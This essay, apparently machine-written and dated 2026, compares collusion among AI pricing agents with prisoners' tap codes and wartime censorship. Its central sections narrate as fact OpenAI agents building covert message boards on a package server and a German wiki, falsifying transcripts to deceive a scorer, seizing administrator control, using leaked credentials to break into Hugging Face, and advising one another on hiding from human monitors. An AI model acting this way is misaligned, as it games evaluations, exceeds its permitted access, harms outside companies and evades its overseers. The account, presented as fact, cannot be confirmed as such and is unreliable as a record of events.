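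Calvano and colleagues found clear evidence in simulations that Q-learners punish price cuts, but Lee cites studies in which too little experimentation produced prices that only looked collusive. Language models fall between these two cases. They write about price wars and adjust their prices accordingly, but their measured retaliation is weak. An aggressive competitor might therefore end their high prices more easily than it could end a cartel's, though customers pay the same markup until that happens.

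These agents also differ from ones that collude against their operator. A pricing agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, and customers pay more as a result. High prices in a simulation are therefore poor evidence that the same model would act against its operator.

### Lost performance compared with talk

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of betrayal. They gave teams of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs, with a known score for every possible outcome. They could then measure the loss from collusion by comparing the team's score with either the best possible score or the score of a team without the suspected colluders' influence. All the agents could send messages on a public channel. In the main test, two agents chosen at random also received a private channel, with no hint that they should misuse it.

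The researchers then compared the agents' actions with their messages. They first calculated how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have had, given the others' choices. If the two partners fall short by 1 point each and the rest of the team by 3, the partners' advantage is 2 points. They then had GPT-5.4 rate the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The partners' advantage rose by 0.31 points, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected actions. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. It rose for 15 when the prompt told the partners to maximise their own joint reward.

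Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often act honestly. For agents without instructions to collude, even the talk may have been innocent. On one of the scales, a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one example, an agent used the private channel to name the job it wanted and suggest that the two agents avoid duplicating work. The test also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

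GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a larger test with 50 paired runs, its partners' advantage rose by 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, which makes a lucky result more likely.

A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag harmless agents, and it would have no messages to read in the pricing experiments. Shared performance is a more direct measure, but few real tasks have a score for every possible outcome.

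### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law has a similar difficulty because it generally requires an agreement. Two shopkeepers who each tell a program to maximise profit, and never contact each other, have not made one, even if their customers pay nearly the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2020, and Lee still described the law this way in October 2026.

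Prosecutors have more evidence to use if a company knew which pricing tools its competitors were using. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's 2023 warning against adopting a pricing tool on the understanding that others in the industry use it and that it will help stabilise prices. They also quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody understands its pricing technology, and that "'the model did it' is not compliance." Glad was describing what prosecutors expect of companies, and prosecutors must still prove an agreement.

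Asking the model is not an adequate check either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion. It said no, although GPT-4 agents had already charged high prices in the researchers' experiments.

Lawmakers could drop the requirement for an agreement and prohibit certain outcomes or programs, but they would risk banning useful programs. Fisher (2025) reports evidence that pricing algorithms can help rents fall faster in a downturn. Better demand forecasts may also tempt cartel members to undercut one another when demand is high. Liability would also be hard to assign. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the two models that followed it, so a rule aimed at the price leader would miss the sellers that gained most.

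A platform that runs a market could act against collusion without proving that the sellers had an agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) that penalised Q-learning programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. In a real market, the same penalty would also penalise an honest seller with higher costs or a better product. Telling language models not to collude is easier, but Lee cites a 2026 experiment in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion, while externally enforced rules did.

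## Why solitary cells did not stop prisoners communicating

Sellers in a market have to see each other's prices, but a prison can try to cut off contact altogether. A guard who blocks every signal between two prisoners does not need to know what the signals would have meant, but the guard or the architect has to think of every route a signal could take.

### Prisons built for silence

In the early nineteenth century, prison reformers worried that prisoners who lived together would corrupt one another. Under their "separate system", each prisoner lived and worked alone. The reformers hoped that solitude and religious teaching would lead to repentance. Eastern State Penitentiary in Philadelphia, which opened in 1829, became the best-known American example. Its architect, John Haviland, had to design a building that would keep hundreds of people in strict solitary confinement, according to the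 prison's *Main Audio Tour*.

Haviland designed the cells so that prisoners would have no reason to leave them. *World's Most Influential Prison* describes cells 8 feet wide and 12 to 16 feet long, most with their own exercise yard. They had flush toilets before the White House did and central heating before the US Capitol. But water and heat reach each cell through pipes, which can also carry sound. HeraldNet's *Inmates' toilet talk can be trouble* reports that prisoners in modern American jails talk to each other through the toilets.

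It is hard to tell how often Eastern State's prisoners communicated despite the solitary cells, because most accounts come from people in authority. A historic structures report on Eastern State Penitentiary notes that prisoners who testified to a legislative committee in 1897 did not criticize the prison, and that all had to return to it afterwards. It also mentions love letters that Elizabeth Velora Elwell wrote to Albert Green Jackson in 1862, while both were prisoners there. Unless they already knew each other, the separation had failed at some point.

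Official accounts of rule-breaking are not neutral either. *The Consequences of Prisoners' Micro-Resistance* (2017), which uses the prison's archives from 1829 to 1875, found that both administrators and critics used incidents of rule-breaking to support what they already believed about prison design. Prisoners often suffered greatly for disobeying and benefited substantially from obeying, so those who did communicate had good reason to hide it.

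Pentonville, which opened in London in December 1842, was meant as a model for all English prisons. Two supporters of its system had written in 1838 that it should affect each prisoner as if the prison held nobody else. *He Must Die or Go Mad in This Place* describes how Pentonville kept more than 500 prisoners in their cells for almost 23 hours a day, for a planned eighteen months. They wore hoods when they moved through the building, sat in closed stalls in the chapel and exercised in separate yards. Those who broke the rules went to dark cells on bread and water, according to *Broken Minds and Beaten Bodies*.

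The regime did serious harm. *Prisoners of Solitude* reports that medical staff and chaplains were recording delusions, panic and depression within weeks. It is less clear whether the regime stopped prisoners communicating. In an 1896 article, *Modern Sociology*, a writer who claimed more than twenty years' experience insisted that prisoners in England had no chance to corrupt one another. But the prisoners could have been tapping messages carefully enough that the writer never noticed.

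### The Russian knock alphabet

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist, spent fifteen months in a St Petersburg fortress without hearing a sound through the walls. In the summer of 1875, after the police had arrested more than 1,500 activists, a woman arrived in the next cell and spoke to the sentry. Discipline among the soldiers soon broke down, and Kropotkin began to hear knocking from all sides.

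At first the prisoners knocked once for A, twice for the next letter and so on. The opening question, "Kto vy?" (Who are you?), took 11, 24, 15, 3 and 33 knocks, 86 in all. A prisoner would repeat it until the neighbour guessed what the numbers meant. The method was slow, but it needed no earlier agreement, because alphabetical order is what game theorists call a focal point, an obvious choice for anyone who can read.

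Prisoners who were strangers could make contact by counting through the alphabet in knocks. They then usually switched to a shortened alphabet in six rows of five letters, knocking the number of the row and then the letter's place in it. This made long conversations practical. If all 30 letters were equally common, it reduced the average from 15.5 knocks per letter to 3.5 + 3 = 6.5.

### Four men in a cell in Hanoi

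American prisoners of the Vietnam War used a similar code in Hoa Lo prison in Hanoi, although they began with notes. *Honor Bound* (Rochester and Kiley, 1998), the US Defense Department's official history of these prisoners, describes how the Navy pilot Robert Shumaker tried to contact another American in March 1965. Shumaker hid a note in the latrine they both used and wrote on the wall where to find it, but the other man had lost his glasses and couldn't see the writing. Guards found a second note in his laundry. Shumaker didn't get a reply until about three months later, when Ronald Storz wrote his own name on toilet paper with a burnt match.

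In late June, the prison needed space for new captives, so guards put Carlyle Harris, Phillip Butler and Robert Peel in Shumaker's cell. According to PBS's *The Tap Code*, the four men expected the guards to split them up again and wanted a way to communicate once they were apart. Harris remembered a code that an Air Force instructor had shown him during a coffee break. American prisoners in Korea had learned it from the British, and it dates back at least to the First World War. The code leaves out K, which C can replace, and arranges the other letters in a five-by-five grid with the rows A to E, F to J, L to P, Q to U and V to Z.

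The sender taps the row number, pauses, and taps the column number. W is in row 5, column 2, so it takes seven taps. WATER takes 7 + 2 + 8 + 6 + 6 = 29. If all letters were equally common, the average would be six taps per letter, three for the row and three for the column. With the usual letter frequencies of English, it is about 5.8. If the prisoners had instead used one tap for the first of the 25 letters, two for the second and so on, the average for equally common letters would have been 13, and WATER would have taken 64 taps.

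Abbreviations saved more time. "When do you think we will go home?" takes 158 taps in full, but prisoners shortened it to WN DO U TK WE GO HOME, which takes 93. At two taps a second, ignoring pauses, that cuts the time from 79 seconds to 47. They signed off with GBU, for "God bless you", which takes 16 taps instead of 68.

With practice, prisoners could send a lot of information with the code. In 1967, the North Vietnamese moved eleven of the most stubborn prisoners to a small prison near Hoa Lo. One day James Stockdale, the senior officer there, used finger signals to send six 50-word messages across the courtyard to Nels Tanner. Tanner memorised each message and tapped it through the walls on both sides, and all six reached everyone within two hours. This is plausible, because if abbreviations cut the average word to two letters, 300 words take 3,600 taps, or half an hour per wall at two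 taps a second. Tanner also reported handling 5,000 words that day, but that figure may be too high, since it would have taken more than eight hours of continuous tapping at the same speed.

### Teaching strangers and warning of guards

New prisoners were hard to teach because interrogators had usually just warned them not to communicate. A neighbour might tap 26 times to suggest the alphabet, then tap 8 and 9 repeatedly until the newcomer recognised the letters H and I as "hi". After that, the neighbour could explain the grid. Others explained it through Morse code, whispers or notes hidden in rice bowls. Somebody carved the grid under a table in the torture room, with an instruction to all prisoners to learn it.

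James Mulligan, a Navy commander captured in spring 1966, did not at first understand the rapping on the wall. A neighbour, John Frederick, taught him the grid, and Mulligan practised for most of the night. The next day he still needed several tries to understand RUOC, for "Are you OK?"

The prisoners soon settled on four basic signals that meant danger, yes, repeat and wait. In one cellblock, someone whistled "Pop Goes the Weasel" when a guard was coming and "Mary Had a Little Lamb" when the danger had passed. Storz had a cell with a view of the entrance and acted as lookout. Stockdale and Samuel Johnson, in the next cell, watched for shadows under their doors as they tapped.

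Simmons's prisoners also had to worry about forged letters, and the Americans faced a similar risk because a guard could in principle have tapped on a wall and posed as a prisoner. The Americans had no secret key, but experienced tappers recognised one another by speed, touch and favourite abbreviations. They also called each other with the rhythm of "Shave and a haircut, two bits", which Americans knew well and guards probably did not.

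### What the guards tried

On 5 July 1965, guards found a note that Shumaker's group had left for another prisoner, Lawrence Guarino, and sent the four men to solitary cells in different parts of the prison. This stopped the four from talking to each other, but each had memorised the code and could teach it to his new neighbours. The guards put them back together after two weeks. By August most of the camp was using the code, and one prisoner told PBS that the building sounded like "a den of runaway woodpeckers".

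Isolation did cause some distrust. Guarino heard the four men in high spirits in one large cell and suspected that they had cooperated with the North Vietnamese to get it. He and another senior officer, Jeremiah Denton, decided to answer the group's notes, and only then learned that the four had been resisting all along.

The guards sometimes listened too. In August 1965 they hid a translator who knew Morse code in an empty cell between two prisoners. Denton tapped a joke to Guarino, and the translator laughed at the punchline. The tap code was not much more secure than Morse. A listener who wrote down the numbers would soon have noticed how often 1-5, the letter E, came up. For sensitive messages, the prisoners sometimes rearranged the letters in the grid, occasionally in ways too complicated for other prisoners to follow.

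The North Vietnamese became much stricter after 24 October 1965, when they discovered a list of policies from Robinson Risner, one of the senior American officers. They posted rules in every cell banning signals and tapping. At a second camp, which the Americans called the Zoo, workers bricked up windows, fitted thick wooden doors and raised the outer wall to 10 feet. These measures cut contact between the buildings for a time. When guards withheld food from cellblocks that refused to bow, the cellblocks could not agree on a common response, and by December everyone at the Zoo was bowing. Contact between the buildings was then restored by a new version of the tap code that Denton had devised, which guards found very hard to detect.

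The guards also used torture. According to Rochester and Kiley, returning prisoners estimated that 95 per cent of the men had been tortured in some form. Torture forced many to make statements, but it also gave them more reason to tap. Through the wall, prisoners could tell newcomers what interrogators would ask, and men from the same squadron could agree on a cover story. Tapping also eased the shame of giving in. After three days of torture in November 1965, Howard Rutledge felt he had failed, until Stockdale tapped, "Don't feel like the Lone Ranger."

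Transfers had much the same effect as the first separation, because men who moved between camps took their techniques with them and learned new ones when they arrived. When guards discovered one method, the prisoners switched to another. One man disconnected a propaganda loudspeaker and used its bare wires to send messages in static until the guards caught him. In spring 1966, Robert Purcell climbed through the space above the ceiling to bring food and messages to injured men.

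The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force states that the North Vietnamese never managed to stop the communication, though the evidence comes almost entirely from the prisoners' side. Rochester and Kiley used memoirs, interviews and debriefings, but Vietnam had not opened its files on how it ran the camps. The guards may also have cared less about silence than about confessions and obedience, which they often obtained, so the tapping does not show that they failed by their own standards.

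### What might have stopped the tapping

Everett Alvarez, the first American to arrive at Hoa Lo, was the last of the original group to join the network. In May 1965, his captors left him alone in a remote corner of the prison. Even after they moved him closer to the others, he couldn't understand the taps because nobody had taught him the code. His isolation lasted until August, when he found messages scratched on the kitchen utensils and replied by scratching his name on a dish.

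Distance therefore kept prisoners from communicating for a while, but the shared kitchen eventually gave them a way to do it. To isolate everyone this way, the guards would have needed empty space around each cell and separate dishes, laundry and latrines for each prisoner, even as the number of prisoners grew. AI agents in separate computing environments may similarly be able to communicate through the software they share.

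Better buildings can remove some of the routes prisoners use to communicate. The deputy warden of an old county jail in Pennsylvania told Police1 that talking through the toilets "won't happen" in its replacement. But the same article reports that neighbours at a maximum-security state prison can talk through the space around the pipes between their cells.

The code was also hard to take away because prisoners could learn its grid in a day and remember it for years, without a written key that guards could confiscate. Solitary confinement gave them long hours to practise and made any human contact more valuable. A prison could reduce the incentive to use the code by allowing some ordinary conversation, but it would have to give up complete isolation.

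Authorities have had more success using the channel than trying to close it. HeraldNet mentions at least two American cases in which prisoners' conversations through the plumbing became testimony or evidence in court. Prison gangs that write orders in cipher take a further risk because, unlike a tapped message, a written note lasts, and codebreakers who intercept it can study it for weeks.

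## How isolated AI agents built message boards in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents ran in separate computing environments but found ways to communicate through a shared software server and public websites, which served the same purpose as the shared kitchen in Hanoi. They wrote most of their messages in readable English, but no one stopped them for weeks.

### Notes on a shared server

A package server stores ready-made software for other programs to install. OpenAI gave its agents one so they could get the software they needed without going on the internet. Many agents shared one login to the server, and each could see traces others had left there.

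OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. The agents had access to the server through a login that OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI trains some of its models to work together through an official messaging tool. The company thinks that agents without the tool began improvising substitutes, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This fits Motwani and colleagues' argument that training for high scores can favour collusion without any wish to deceive.

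The largest board grew out of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

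Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the incident. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board. Nearly all the agents that joined the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

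Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for the intended method. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the calculated flag would have earned a perfect score.

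### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. It took over the founder's notes and organised three lines of work: replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying transcripts and interfering with the scoring. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with the second agent.

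The agents also made up rules to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent could post "HOLD" to tell others to wait or "VETO" to block a plan, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. When one such file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work this well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none replied.

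On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, which protected them against the kind of forgery Simmons's prisoners feared. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures did not hide the messages, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

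Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. An agent might disable its target program to see whether an easier version would replace it, or arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board after the agent had stopped running. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a dangerous test and never reported back, and within about ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

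Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

The argument about the score relied on the same mistake as the rest of the project. The agents called any agent that had seen the calculated flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. If METR is right that the scorer made no such check, poisoned agents could still have earned full marks, so the volunteers gave up more than they realised.

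At least one of these experiments gave the group something useful. Early on 11 July, with technical help from several other agents, a volunteer got the board the first part of the exact command that ran the scorer.

The group had little of the cheating that weakens cartels. METR did not notice agents trying to use the others' work without contributing, and explicit trades were rare. But the agents had less reason to cheat than companies do, because they were all looking for a general way to fool the scorer and one agent's success did not lower another's score. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how agents with competing interests would behave.

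### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents began to run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, and they downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

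At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR had AI programs classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined. An agent could give more than one reason.

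| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or their share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

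METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the smaller differences may mean little. The table still suggests that most agents joined because they expected to learn something useful, and that orders from a coordinator mattered less.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified taking part with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

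METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. It found between three and six, none of which did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the board and treated it as the authority. Agents on this board could therefore recruit almost openly, with far less risk of being reported than human conspirators face.

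### What the investigators could check

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the May message boards, the company's response, how well its safeguards worked and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

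METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR could not rule out that some of its AI analysts had deliberately misled it.

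These problems affect the findings about the agents' intentions more than the message counts. The investigators counted messages mainly with simple text searches of the server's records, and they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. To determine what the agents were trying to achieve and whether they meant to deceive people, the investigators relied much more on the AI analysts' judgement.

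*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, criticized these terms. He compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is partly fair, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and METR could not question it or run it again. But OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

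### The alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's report also shows what the company knew at each stage.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left the first notes on the package server | Reports no response |
| About 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
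| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and found the board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and closed the known holes |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board | Allowed evaluations to resume on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
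| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, stopped the runs and began containment |

The 27 June alert was for agents scanning the network, but the staff who investigated it traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. Some OpenAI staff therefore knew about the board two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. They advised letting the run continue, and the report doesn't explain why.

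A week later, staff responding to the outage treated it as a break-in. They removed the shared login, blocked the routes the agents had used and moved to a fresh server, which erased the old messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The server fixes did not change the agents' habit of looking for one another.

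The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later, agents were writing to each other again through a different feature of the rebuilt server. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the old board existed. If the model had learned to look for such a board, erasing the messages could not have removed that knowledge from its weights.

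Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while following up the latest alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

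OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. How bad the 27 June decision was depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out harmless, which OpenAI does not report. But the responders had already identified the message board, so they had more to go on than an unexplained alert.

British intelligence ignored a similar warning during the Second World War. The Special Operations Executive, which sent agents into occupied Europe, gave its radio operators security checks, such as deliberate spelling mistakes at agreed places in each message. A captured operator could leave out the check to warn London. In March 1942 the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, an operator in the Netherlands, and made him transmit under their control. Lauwers left out his check, but headquarters kept replying and sending more agents. In this operation, known as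 the Englandspiel ("England game"), the Germans captured more than 50 agents and killed most of them.

A missing check was weaker evidence than a message board, because operators who were still free sometimes forgot to include it. In both cases, though, the warning reached people who could have acted on it. Acting would have meant immediately losing a spy network or an evaluation run, while the harm from carrying on was still uncertain.

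OpenAI has since changed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. Under a similar rule, London would have treated every operator who left out a check as captured until it had proof that they were free. If false alarms are common, such a rule will often halt work unnecessarily, and staff may become too quick to declare an alarm false.

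### The German wiki

The second incident became public on 4 September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, they had searched the open web for traces of other AI agents. They found about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone could edit. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the site was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

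Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began to post lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, after making test edits on a different wiki on 11 May. A human moderator removed the posts as spam on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week. When they noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies and told one another where to find them. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

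The posts are public, but who wrote them, why, and how the posting ended must partly be inferred. The agents used about 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Neither fact proves that the agents were OpenAI's, because anyone can choose a name and Microsoft has many other customers, but OpenAI later confirmed the incident. The number of agents remains unclear because one agent can use several names.

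The messages suggest that the agents had limited time to answer research questions and left answers for each other. Ars Technica wrote that OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking ability. The agents did share ways around their restrictions, but one of the pages they tried to save was about construction wages, which fits a research task better.

How the activity ended is less certain. The wiki's records show visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, after which the agents abruptly stopped. Von Arx and colleagues infer that employees probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The training run could also have ended on schedule. Unnamed insiders told Reuters, which Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public. Their account supports the charge that the company kept quiet, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew in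 June.

Nobody has explained how so many agents found the same obscure website. Willison suggests that training may have stored the site's location in the model's weights, so that new agents started with it. If so, deleting the pages would not have stopped new agents from going to the same site.

In *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, Stan (2026) emphasises that outsiders discovered the board by searching the internet. The wiki's moderator had noticed the posts three months earlier, but had no obvious reason to connect what looked like spam with an AI company on another continent.

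*Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on the day the findings appeared, OpenAI said it was investigating. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In a later statement, it described the incident as a case of misalignment, a failure of an AI system to follow human intentions, similar to others it had disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish its own framework. It did not say when it learned about the wiki.

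The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover these events and that voluntary reporting has limits.

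Volunteers soon found more sites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). The sites reported in Fortune (2026) are much smaller than the German board. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher, and they exchanged more than 100 messages on some text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, predicts in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems. Two large incidents at one company within three months are limited evidence for a general forecast. But several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. METR also notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

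### Messages that anyone could have read

The agents on the package server wrote in abbreviated English full of technical terms. The investigators found it hard to follow without context, but it was not a secret code. Most of the raw entries were pieces of files, and METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. Most of the other files were damaged or incomplete. Anyone with a web browser could read the posts on the wiki.

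Both boards were covert channels, but their users rarely used steganography, so the mathematical limits on detecting hidden messages did not protect the agents. A person who read a random one in every thousand messages and files on the July board would have seen about 70. The agents remained undisturbed because almost nobody was reading and the staff who did find the board let the run continue.

The agents were not open about everything, though. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, and some falsified parts of their transcripts, mainly to fool the scorer they imagined. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. According to Nolan, agents also shared advice on the wiki about hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Agents that expected someone to read their board might write differently.

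OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its product's software and instructions could cut the rate at which models compromised outside systems more than 100-fold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

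METR also thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, although it did not assess this. The argument is a reason to think customers faced a smaller risk, but it is less reassuring about research, where developers run their newest models and sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought during training and evaluation, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

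OpenAI made these estimates after it knew what to look for, and it does not report how often the same safeguards would flag innocent runs. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when there are so many agents. It would cut the 700 that joined the attack to seven, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main board. The real number could be higher or lower than seven, because most agents joined after they saw that others had.

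The critics Nolan quotes mainly worry about who checks such claims. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, points out that METR's access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, which gives METR a reason to limit its scrutiny. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Krueger would prefer dozens of independent investigators with as much time and access as they need.

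Krueger also warns that the next incident will involve smarter models. When the wiki incident became public, OpenAI was already releasing a smarter model, Astra. OpenAI had found in its own tests that Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

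## Reading, banning and rewriting messages: wartime censors and AI text monitors

Almost nobody was reading the agents' message boards in 2026. During the Second World War, by contrast, the United States and Britain employed thousands of people to read letters and cables. These censors also banned some kinds of content and reworded some of the messages they let through. Operators of AI agents can use all three methods.

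### A million letters a day

American censorship began within an hour of the attack on Pearl Harbor, with cables and radiotelephone calls between Hawaii and the mainland. Twelve days later, President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship and gave its director "absolute discretion" over international communications, according to the U.S. National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. The director, Byron Price, was an Associated Press editor who thought only people who disliked censorship should be allowed to practise it. Price's final report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war*, lists the office's two tasks as keeping information and goods from the enemy and collecting intelligence.

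*The War on Words* (McDaniel, 1972) drew on the office's official report and interviews with former censors. The staff peaked at 14,462 in February 1943. More than 10,000 people worked on the mail at the busiest time, and over a million letters a day passed through their stations. That is about 100 letters per employee, which would leave about five minutes for each letter in an eight-hour shift if every employee did nothing but read.

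The censors did not read every letter. SOFREP's *The War Department's Military Intelligence Division (MID) Censorship School* reports that the staff read a million pieces of civilian mail a week and monitored 350,000 cables and telegrams. Both mail figures can be right if censors read about one letter in seven, but one source may have confused days with weeks.

Before opening an envelope, a censor compared the addresses on it with a secret watch list. Censors also learned to recognise unusual handwriting, because a spy could easily change a return address. Most had been teachers, housewives, bankers or other civilians and had little more than a week's training. Together, the translators covered more than a hundred languages. A separate technical division, with chemists and physicists, looked for invisible ink.

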